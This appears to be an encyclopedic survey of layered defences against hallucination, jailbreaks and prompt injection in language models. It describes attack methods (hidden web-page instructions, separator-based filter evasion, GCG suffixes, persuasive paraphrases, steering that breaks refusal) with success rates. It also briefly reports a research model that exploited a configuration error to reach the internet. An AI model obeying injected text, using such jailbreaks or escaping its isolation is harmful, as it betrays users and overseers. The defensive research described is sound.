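# Layered defences against hallucination and adversarial prompts in generative models: adversarial training, guardrails and uncertainty-based fallbacks

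## Hallucination, adversarial prompts and the idea of layered defence

Generative models learn from large collections of text, images or sound and then produce new material of the same kind. The best known are language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that search the web, write code and send messages for their users. Language models have two well-known weaknesses. They can state falsehoods as confidently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. People can also word an input so that a model misbehaves, for instance by producing material that its developer trained it to refuse. Such inputs are called adversarial prompts. No known method removes either weakness, so developers combine several partial defences so that one can catch what another misses.

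### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature". Raising the temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly, while lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. The software picks one token from this distribution and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

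Suppose a visitor asks the assistant on a small town's tourist office website when the old footbridge opened. The model has generated "The footbridge opened in" and assigns a probability of 30% to 1931, 25% to 1932 and 10% to 1913, with the rest spread over other years. It will produce a year because a year fits there, and the sentence will read equally well whichever year it is. No step in this process looks up the bridge. The spread of probabilities suggests that the model has little information about the date, but the visitor sees only the finished sentence. Once "1931" is in the text, later tokens build on it, and the next sentence may well include an invented detail, such as a mayor who cut the ribbon that year.

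Training changes the probabilities but not this procedure. The first and longest stage adjusts the model to give high probability to text that people wrote, which includes mistakes, fiction and outdated information. A high probability therefore means that a continuation is typical, and typical continuations are often but not always true. Later stages reward answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. This helps, but much of the scoring rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance.

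Safety is also statistical. Training a model to refuse makes harmful continuations unlikely in contexts that resemble the training examples. But the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and that probability depends on the whole context, including any words an attacker chose. Some systems discard the least likely tokens before picking one, but this helps little once the attacker's wording has made the harmful continuation likely.

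### Failures with and without an opponent

A hallucination is a fluent, confident output that is false or that the model's sources do not support. The guessed year is an example. Lack of support matters once the assistant has documents to work from. If the tourist office's leaflet gives no date and the model supplies one anyway, that is a hallucination even if the year is right.

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content that it was trained to refuse. For example, the tourist office's assistant might be trained not to mock real people, but a visitor could get a rude verse about the mayor by asking for it as a song in a comic play. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define jailbreaks formally in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research. The attacker starts with a request P that the model would refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge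 finds that the response fulfils P. The judge sees only the original request, not the disguised one, because the disguise may have changed the wording too much for anyone to recognise the intent.

In prompt injection, the model follows instructions placed in material it reads, such as a web page. A café owner might add white text on a white background to the café's page, telling any AI to recommend the café. An assistant opens the page to check the opening hours and passes the recommendation on to a user who has done nothing unusual. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection. It uses "prompt injection" more broadly for any attacker-controlled content that the model or the application treats as instructions, so a jailbreak is one possible aim of an injection, alongside data theft and the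 misuse of tools.

The last kind of adversarial prompt is the small text perturbation, an edit that changes how a model responds without changing the meaning for a person. For example, someone can get a swear word past a simple filter on the tourist office's online guestbook by putting full stops between the letters. Xu and colleagues list reordered tokens, inserted separators and extra spaces as one family of jailbreaks. Natanzi and Tang point out that similar edits also work against the filters that guard a model, and conclude that filtering by words alone is fragile.

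Hallucination differs from the other three because it involves no opponent. Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and use "attack" only for intentional acts. The visitor who asks about the footbridge wants the right answer. The hallucination rate is therefore an average over the questions people happen to ask, and a tester can estimate it from a fair sample of those questions.

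Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so a failure rate measured on random prompts understates the risk they pose. If a harmful request gets through once in 10,000 random tries, ordinary users will hardly ever see it happen. An attacker who makes 10,000 independent tries has a 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once, and real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal. Xu and colleagues found considerably fewer studies of defences than of attacks, and less variety among them, partly because an attacker needs only one path that works.

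### One question, three layers

The defences have three layers: the trained model, the checks around it, and an uncertainty estimate with a fallback for doubtful answers. The footbridge question passes through all three.

The visitor's question first reaches a guardrail. Guardrails are components outside the model's training that inspect inputs or outputs while the system runs and can block or change them. Developers first built them to keep out harmful content. Here, a small classifier labels the question harmless and lets it through.

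The model then drafts its answer: "The footbridge opened in 1931." Before release, its developer may have used adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs or internal states chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to behave well on them. Researchers first developed the technique for image classifiers, which could mislabel an image after pixel changes too slight for a person to notice. Language-model developers later adapted it to defend against jailbreaks. It does very little for an innocent question about a bridge.

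Before the draft reaches the user, a second guardrail checks it for harmful content and again finds none. A newer type of guardrail compares the answer with the source documents. It would detect that the leaflet contains no date, provided that it is installed and the system has the leaflet.

The remaining layer estimates the model's uncertainty. One simple way to do this is to ask the model the same question several times. If the answers are 1931, 1913 and 1932, there is good reason to doubt all of them, and the system uses a fallback instead of giving its first answer. It might abstain, ask the visitor which bridge they mean, search the town archive or pass the question to a member of staff. This layer was originally meant for honest errors rather than deliberate attacks, and engineers were already letting pattern-recognition machines reject unclear cases decades before language models existed.

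The request for the rude verse about the mayor goes through the same layers with different results. The model may refuse if its training covered something similar. If the comic-play disguise works on the model, the output guardrail may still catch the verse, because it can judge the finished text apart from the story around the request. The uncertainty estimate probably won't flag it, since a model can be quite sure how a rude verse goes. Describing the system as three layers of defence therefore slightly overstates the protection, because often only one or two of them suit a given request.

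The research literature shows the same split. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreak defences by the stage at which they act: screens on the input, safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the developer puts before each conversation), further training of the model, interventions while the model is choosing tokens, and filters on the output. None of these five categories covers abstaining because of doubt. According to the survey, further training adds almost no overhead to each answer but has to be repeated for every model, while defences that leave the model unchanged often need extra model calls for every query.

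### Where the idea comes from

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, a concept closely associated with the nuclear industry. An advisory group of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, described it as fundamental to the safety of nuclear installations. A reactor has systems to prevent accidents, systems to cool the reactor if prevention fails, and a containment structure in case cooling fails too.

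The most familiar picture of layered defence is a row of Swiss cheese slices, usually credited to the British psychologist James Reason. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) shows that three people developed it over more than a decade. Reason was studying human error, and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, contributed the idea of defence in depth. In 1987 the two sketched the first version on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. This layered model of accidents appeared in print about ten years before the cheese image did. Rob Lee suggested the cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in 2000 to explain the model to doctors, who knew less about the study of human error than pilots or reactor operators did.

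In *Human error*, Reason (2000) described alarms, trained staff and written procedures as slices whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

Computer security adopted defence in depth to deal with deliberate attackers. McGuiness (2001), in *Defense In Depth*, defined it as protecting a network with a series of mechanisms, so that if one fails, another is already in place to stop the attack. The paper considers three kinds of attacker: an amateur who runs ready-made tools against the whole internet, a skilled intruder who studies one company, and an employee who already has a login. A firewall stops much of what the amateur sends, but not an infected email attachment that a member of staff opens, so the network also needs anti-virus software and some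 user education.

The attachment example assumes that the layers fail in different places, and layered defence depends on that assumption. The IAEA's 2006 safety principles, as reproduced in lecture slides at the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, make this a requirement: "The independent effectiveness of the different levels of defence is a necessary element". If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if all three miss the same 10%, the second and third layers add nothing.

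Even accidents can violate the assumption that layers fail independently. At Chernobyl, as Reason recounts, the operators switched off one safety system after another, so a single group of people opened holes in several slices. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), a paper on how health professionals understand the metaphor, notes that the holes open and close at random and align by chance, and that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Attacks on language models strain the assumption more than accidents do, because an attacker acts deliberately and can keep trying until something gets through every layer. Researchers have to measure how far the layers of real systems fail together.

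AI developers have nonetheless adopted both the approach and its name. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". They range from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that developers in general were moving towards layered safeguards to limit the damage when a single one fails. The report's 2026 edition also uses the Swiss cheese model, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

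Policy discussion of layered defence mostly concerns misuse and tends to omit hallucination. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, describes five current practices: filtering data before training, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. None of them is a method for detecting when the system lacks the knowledge to answer.

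### Hard limits outside the model

Access control, the fourth item on GovAI's list, uses fixed rules in ordinary software, whereas the three layers (training, guardrails and uncertainty estimates) depend on statistical judgements about text, which are sometimes wrong. If the tourist office's assistant can read the booking calendar but not change it, a hidden instruction to cancel every booking can at worst make the assistant display a strange message.

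Security engineers call the general rule least privilege, which McGuiness explains as giving each person only the access that their work requires. The rule matters more as models gain tools. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Their proposed architecture keeps deterministic controls such as least privilege separate from efforts to make the model itself robust. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* combines the two approaches, with access controls and limits on what may leave a system (egress controls) as the foundation and training the model to refuse harmful requests as an additional layer.

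Hard limits don't prevent a model from giving a visitor a false date for the footbridge, because it needs no special permission to do so. They also have gaps, usually where someone has misconfigured them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company's monitors detected the isolation failure.

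## How hallucination and adversarial prompting are connected

On the evidence so far, hallucinations and jailbreaks are connected, but only to a limited extent. Some researchers have argued that they share a cause, in which case one defence could treat both and developers wouldn't need separate layers. Others have found that making a model more truthful can also make it easier to misuse. Some changes inside a model affect both failures, for better or worse, so developers can't count on a fix for one to help with the other.

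### Hallucinations as adversarial examples

In *LLM Lies* (2023), Yao, Ning and colleagues argued that hallucinations are another form of adversarial example, like the slightly altered pictures that fool image classifiers. They collected common-sense questions that a model answered correctly and wrote a false answer to each. An automatic search then altered the prompt until the model gave the false answer. One version replaced only a few tokens in the question, so that a person would still recognise it. The other started from random tokens and ended with gibberish. Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, responded to both kinds of prompt by dating the start of the Second World War to 2022.

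The lightly edited questions produced the chosen falsehood in 92.31% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 53.85% on Llama-2-7B-chat. Gibberish prompts did so in 80.77% and 30.77% of cases, respectively. All four figures are multiples of 1/26, so the test may have included as few as 26 questions.

The paper also offers a proof. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its attention blocks then mix information between positions by taking weighted averages:

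oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W eⱼ, where Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = 1

The output at position i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W eⱼ, where eⱼ is the embedding of token j, W is a matrix learned in training, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to token j. The weights for each position sum to 1. An attacker who wants the output for some other token t can add eₜ − eⱼ to every embedding eⱼ, which turns each one into eₜ. The weighted average of identical embeddings is that same embedding, so the output is W eₜ whatever the weights are. Yao and colleagues altered embeddings to make Vicuna-7B produce 99.86% of the tokens in its vocabulary.

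The proof is sound but says little about ordinary hallucinations. It replaces the whole input with copies of one token, and so mainly shows that a model's output depends on its input. That would also be true of a model that never made anything up. The experiment shows that people can induce falsehoods on purpose, but the visitor who asks when the footbridge opened has not searched for a wording that fails. Yao and colleagues also define a hallucination as any response that departs from the facts, which makes every successful attack of this kind a hallucination by definition. (They propose a filter based on the model's uncertainty as well, which belongs with the methods for combining layers.)

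### False details in the question

People can also induce a hallucination without any automatic search, by including a false detail in the question. A visitor might ask the tourist office's assistant how long the repairs took after the footbridge collapsed in 1950. If the bridge never collapsed, the assistant should say so, and an answer such as "eight months" would be a hallucination.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in medicine. They put fabricated details into clinical case descriptions and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on one. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and prompting method. An instruction designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%.

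Changing the temperature made no significant difference. When a question assumes that a collapse happened, even the most likely continuation may well be a detail about the collapse.

These rates don't show how often doctors' everyday questions lead to hallucinations. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the study as unlike real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Still, false details can reach a model by accident, for example through a mistake in a patient's notes. In a follow-up study described by HLTH (2026), models tended to accept confident clinical language as true. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models were generally less susceptible, with some exceptions.

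A successful attack can also produce a false answer. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports a test of three commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. Injected text led to unsafe or unsuitable recommendations in 102 of 108 trials, and one type of injection used invented research and guidelines. Checking answers against genuine sources could catch such false information, whether an attacker supplied it or the model hallucinated it.

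But this overlap covers only part of each problem. The assistant guessed the year of the footbridge without being attacked, and the rude verse about the mayor needn't contain a false statement. A common cause of both problems would have to lie in how the model works.

### The case for a shared mechanism

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, looked for such a cause in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They described each failure with a loss function, a number that an optimiser tries to make small. For a jailbreak the loss is

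L_jailbreak = −log p(y* | x)

where x is the altered input and y* is the harmful answer. The loss shrinks as the harmful answer becomes more likely. For a hallucination they used the attention weights instead:

L_hallucination = Σᵢ (−log Aᵢₜ + λ Σⱼ≠ₜ log Aᵢⱼ)

This loss shrinks as attention concentrates on one chosen token t, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises attention to the other tokens. Jin and colleagues derived conditions under which the two losses approach the same limit. They also argued that the losses' gradients, which give the direction of steepest change, largely agree. To test this, they ran 80 optimisation steps on each of 50 common-sense questions, using two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Both losses fell steadily, and the similarity between their gradients stayed above 0.93, where 1 means the same direction.

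The theory has weak points. The result about limits assumes that λ is close to zero, while the result about gradients assumes it is large, so the two don't describe the same situation. The hallucination loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true, and a model could concentrate on one token and still answer correctly. It is also unsurprising that both losses fall while an optimiser is reducing them.

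The experiments with actual defences are more persuasive. Jin and colleagues took two methods designed against hallucination and two designed against jailbreaks, and tried all four on both problems. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Defence | Designed against | Correct answers on HallusionBench | Attack success rate of FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 34.8% |
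| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

HallusionBench tests hallucination with questions about misleading pictures, and FigStep is a jailbreak that places its request inside an image. Every method tested reduced both hallucinations on HallusionBench and jailbreaks with FigStep. VCD, which was designed to reduce hallucination, prevented more jailbreaks than Goal Prioritization, which was designed as a jailbreak defence. The results followed the same pattern on MiniGPT-4.

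A shared mechanism is one explanation, but there are simpler ones. OPERA and VCD change how a model uses images, which could disrupt an attack delivered in an image. The jailbreak defences are extra instructions that may simply make the model more careful. Jin and colleagues did not report a false refusal rate, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

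### When truthfulness weakens refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, studied the same question in text-only language models and found a conflict between truthfulness and safety. They first tested two existing methods for making models more truthful. ITI strengthens parts of the model that promote factual answers, while TruthX pushes the model's internal state in a direction associated with truth. Both methods improved the factual accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

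They then studied the effect in a simpler form, using steering. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Steering changes them while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers v, multiplied by a coefficient α:

h′ = h + αv

Mahmoud and colleagues found their direction by training a very small add-on to the model on questions paired with wrong answers. A positive coefficient pushes the model towards hallucination, and a negative one pushes it away. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. To measure safety, they used two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply was unsafe.

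| Coefficient | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success rate | StrongReject attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

With steering set to −5, the model answered nearly twice as many factual questions correctly as without steering, but also gave unsafe replies to about three quarters of the AdvBench requests.

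To find out why, the researchers examined the model's attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head computes its own weighted average of the text. The researchers silenced one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed:

C = [log P(wrong) − log P₋ₕ(wrong)] − [log P(right) − log P₋ₕ(right)]

P is the probability with all heads working and P₋ₕ the probability without head h. If C is positive, the head makes the wrong answer more likely. The researchers applied the same method to refusals and harmful replies to find the heads that support refusal. The two groups overlapped noticeably, and steering towards truthfulness weakened both. When the researchers patched the activations of the top 20 overlapping heads in the original model, its attack success rate rose considerably.

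That last experiment is good evidence that these heads contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole trade-off, because it measured only attack success, not accuracy. The researchers had also located the refusal heads using 157 harmful requests on which steering had already broken the model's refusals, which biased the sample toward heads that steering affects.

### Protecting refusal during training

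Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a remedy for a related problem. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) often weakens refusals, even when the examples are harmless. They suspected that the same overlap was the cause, since training that changes a head to improve the model's answers may also damage the refusal information the head carries.

Their method first separates the two kinds of information with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature then tends to stand for one thing, even where a single head mixes several. The researchers identified the features that matter most for refusals and those that matter most for wrong answers, and dropped any that appeared in both lists. The remaining refusal features define a set of directions S. At each training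 step, the method removes the part of the gradient g that lies along those directions:

g⊥ = g − Π_S(g)

Training then uses only g⊥. If refusal ran north to south on a map, the model could still move east or west.

The method worked well in the fine-tuning tests. After the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless common-sense questions with LoRA, a standard low-cost technique, its AdvBench attack success rate rose from 0.77% to 2.88%. With the protection it was 0.58%. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the protection reduced the rate from 55.19% to 4.04%. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left it at 40%, so the choice of features mattered. Average accuracy on seven tasks was slightly lower than with unprotected LoRA, at 75.09% against 76.37%. Results on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were similar. (The paper also claims a gain of about 19 points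 over plain fine-tuning, but the seven scores it lists for plain fine-tuning average 68.7% and not the stated 56.15%, so the gain is closer to 6 points.)

The researchers applied the remedy to fine-tuning and not to the steered model, so it did not recover what steering had lost. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the protected model scored 36.5% after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 34.8% for the original. The model became slightly more truthful and kept its refusals, but this doesn't show that a developer can get the large improvement at −5 without the jailbreaks.

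### How general the trade-off is

The steering results come from one small model, and most of the damage occurs at strong settings. At −2, the AdvBench rate rises only from 0.8% to 2.2%, but accuracy also rises by only 1.2 percentage points, about 10 questions in a set of 800, which could be chance. Steering at full strength may also do more general damage, since some of the steered replies printed in the paper open with garbled words such as "I'm't". Mahmoud and colleagues also ran ITI on three Llama-2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found AdvBench rates between 8.85% and 25.96%. Without figures for the same models before the intervention, it is hard to say how much of this ITI caused.

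In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) confirm that steering can weaken refusals, but their results suggest that the effect is not specific to truthfulness. They steered six models towards nine traits and tried simple, well-known jailbreaks on them. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering towards sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, generally raised it, even though sycophancy is hardly a form of truthfulness.

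Li and colleagues traced the effect to the overlap between each steering vector and a "refusal direction", which earlier research had found by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Vectors that pointed against this direction made jailbreaks easier, while those that pointed along it made them harder. Under one of the attacks, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in the five larger models, though with only nine traits per model, and almost none in the smallest. Although the overlap can be a good predictor of the harm, subtracting it from each steering vector typically shrank the change in attack success by just 15% to 25%.

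*Steering Externalities* (2026) likewise found that steering for harmless purposes raises jailbreak risk. It points to the first few tokens of an answer, which largely determine whether the model refuses. Steering can make these tokens less likely to begin a refusal, and the rest of the answer then follows from them.

The main contrary evidence comes from *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests five steering methods on three small models. Steering to reduce hallucination generally had few side effects. However, the benchmark's standard setting rejects any steering that noticeably changes the model's output on ordinary instructions, which rules out many strong interventions. Without this filter, steering against hallucination was more effective, but its side effects often more than doubled. In one such test, Llama-3.1-8B became partly jailbroken even though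 the researchers steered it only on prompts that seemed to need it. These results are therefore compatible with the table from Mahmoud and colleagues, in which the harm appears mainly at higher steering strengths.

Better methods may let developers avoid more of the harm. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method that learns which part of a steering vector damages safety and removes it while keeping the intended effect. The method does not start from a known refusal direction.

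Steering a model to say "I don't know" more often can also make it refuse more harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate groups of refusal directions, one related to safety rules and another to the model's limits and to unclear questions. This suggests that the two kinds of refusal might be adjusted independently. But at high strength the directions behaved almost identically, and all of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

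Jin and colleagues found helpful effects and Mahmoud and colleagues found harmful ones, plausibly because one fix made the model less forthcoming and the other made it more so. Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness partly as not holding back relevant information, and their steered model became more forthcoming in general. An instruction to be careful encourages the model to hold back, which may reduce both failures but also lose some useful answers. None of these studies tests this explanation directly. If it is right, the effect of a fix depends on how it works as well as on which failure it targets.

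### Measuring both failures

Developers should measure both hallucination and resistance to attack after every change aimed at either. Ordinary quality tests can miss a drop in resistance. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, steering usually changed scores on two standard knowledge tests by less than 5 percentage points, even though it made some models far easier to jailbreak. The tests also need to include known jailbreaks. Steering typically shifted the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 points, but with a simple jailbreak added, the increase often exceeded 30 points.

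For the tourist office, this could mean keeping three fixed sets of prompts and running them before and after each change. One set would contain factual questions, including some about things that don't exist. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used 45 such questions to test orthodontic advice, because any substantive detail about something that doesn't exist is unsupported. Another set would contain requests that the assistant should refuse, both plain and disguised. The last would contain harmless requests, since steering towards refusal also raised the false refusal rate in Li's experiments. If the change has an adjustable strength, the developer should test several settings, because moving from −2 to −3 in Mahmoud's experiment raised the AdvBench attack success rate from 2.2% to 27.9%.

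## Training the model to withstand adversarial prompts

Adversarial training, unlike steering, permanently changes a model's weights, using attacks that developers run during training. The method has made small open models much harder to jailbreak, and in 2026 researchers used it to make models ignore most injected instructions. But the protection weakens against attacks unlike those in training, and the trained models often refuse harmless requests.

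### The min-max problem

Researchers describe adversarial training as a min-max problem. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, write it as:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x̂ ∈ N(x)} L(f_θ(x̂), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training example is a prompt x and the answer y that the developer wants, and E averages over all the examples. N(x) is the set of altered prompts an attacker could send instead of x, and x̂ is one of them. The model's response to x̂ is f_θ(x̂), and the loss L is large when this response is far from y. The inner part of the formula finds the altered prompt with the largest loss, and the outer part finds weights that keep this loss small. Ordinary training leaves out the inner part and uses x unaltered.

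For language models, the loss usually has three terms:

L = log P(harmful answer | x̂) − log P(refusal | x̂) − log P(helpful answer | u)

Reducing L makes the harmful answer to the altered prompt less likely and a refusal more likely. The refusal term is necessary because a harmful request has many harmful answers, and making one unlikely does not prevent the others. The last term rewards helpful answers to an ordinary request u, since the model could otherwise reach a low loss by refusing everything.

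Suppose the tourist office's developer wants the assistant to stop mocking the mayor. A training step starts with a request for a rude verse, an example of such a verse and an example of a polite refusal. The software holds the weights fixed and searches N(x) for the altered request that makes the verse most likely. It then changes the weights slightly to make the verse less likely and the refusal more likely in response to that altered request. In the same step, it also trains on an ordinary question, such as when the museum opens. The next step needs a new search because the old request may no longer work on the changed weights.

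Repeating the search makes a large difference. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the altered prompts in advance, using the original model, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. Even a repeated search cannot try every altered prompt, so training protects against the worst changes the search found, and an attacker may find worse ones.

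### Choosing what the attacker may change

Methods differ mainly in what N(x) contains. The obvious choice is text, since real attackers send text. R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) ran an automatic attack called GCG during training. GCG adds a string of tokens to a request, and finding an effective string is slow because tokens can't change gradually. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took more than 100 GPU-hours. In tests by Dékány et al., R2D2 reduced GCG's success rate on Zephyr-7B from 85% to zero. But persuasive paraphrases of the same requests still worked 65% of the time, and the model answered only 30% of a set of simple harmless questions, down from 100%.

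Continuous adversarial training (CAT), also from 2024, changes the embeddings instead of the tokens. Embeddings can change gradually, so the software can calculate which way to move them and needs only a few steps. N(x) then contains everything within a distance ε of the real embeddings e(x):

N(x) = { e(x) + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Most of these altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, but CAT still protected Zephyr-7B against text attacks. It reduced the success rate of paraphrases to 25% and used about a tenth of the compute R2D2 needed.

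CAPO, a variant of CAT with a similar running time, needs no separate set of ordinary requests. It measures how much more likely the refusal has become, relative to the harmful answer, since training began, and aims for a fixed increase instead of an ever larger one. This limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. Results vary a lot between models. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAPO reduced the average attack success rate from 11.25% to zero on Llama-2-7B, but only from 85% to about 44% on Mistral-7B. The share of simple harmless questions that the Llama model answered also fell, from 100% to 85%.

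Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the same kind of change to the activations of the model's hidden layers. It needed the least compute of the methods in Dékány's comparison but was the hardest to tune. One version left Zephyr-7B almost as easy to jailbreak as before. A stricter version resisted better, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. In a Llama-3-8B model released by LAT's developers, at least one attack succeeded for 40% of requests, compared with 90% for the original model. Dékány and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result with the public code, and at least one attack succeeded for 67.5% of requests to their own version.

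MixAT, the method that Dékány and colleagues proposed, combines text and embeddings. It paraphrases the request and then shifts the embeddings of the paraphrase:

N(x) = { e(x′) + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

R(x) is the set of paraphrases. By default, about half of the training batches start from a paraphrase and the rest from the plain request. The table compares the methods on Zephyr-7B. The worst-case rate is the share of requests broken by either the plain wording or any of six kinds of attack. The last column uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

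| Method | What training changes | Estimated cost | Worst-case attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | Text | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | Embeddings | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, milder version | Activations | $8 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| LAT, stricter version | Activations | $8 | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| MixAT | Paraphrases and embeddings | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
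| MixAT with some GCG | As above, plus GCG text | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% |

MixAT has the best balance here. Shifting the embeddings of paraphrases also worked better than training on paraphrases and shifted embeddings separately, which gave a worst-case rate of 22.5% and answered only 47.2% of the harmless requests. The test used just 40 harmful requests, however, so MixAT's 15% stands for six of them, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 6% and 30%. (The paper also gives this rate as 12.5%, a difference of one request.)

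All of these methods search for an attack at every training step, which takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that, for classifiers built on language models, an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation. Circuit breakers, a 2024 method also known as representation rerouting, don't need this search. The developer trains the model so that internal states that would lead to a harmful answer lead to a refusal instead. The training doesn't depend on how an attacker might reach those states.

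Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests. The defence cut the GCG attack's success rate from 39% to 3%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request still succeeded 56% of the time. The model's MMLU score hardly changed. It also answered as many harmless XSTest requests as before, although the XSTest result is weak evidence because the training data included XSTest.

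### Why protection can carry over from embeddings to text

It is not obvious why CAT works, since it trains on inputs that nobody can type. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each prompt contains N pairs of inputs and outputs that follow an unknown linear rule, then a new input whose output the model has to predict. During training, an adversary shifts the embeddings of the inputs by up to ε. In the test, an adversary instead shifts the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ. Fu and Wang proved that the model's error in the test is at most a constant plus a term of the order of

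(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes this term smaller, so training against shifted embeddings limits the damage that shifted inputs can do. Intuitively, a change to the input can affect the rest of the model only by changing the embeddings, and the model has already trained on such changes.

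The theory has limits. The constant doesn't shrink as ε grows. For a given embedding matrix, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model also implies that the model's predictions approach zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero can't be manipulated, but it is useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything. Real jailbreaks are also rarely small shifts, since a paraphrase can replace most of a request's tokens and change its length. The proof makes it plausible that some protection carries over to real jailbreaks, but it gives no estimate of how much.

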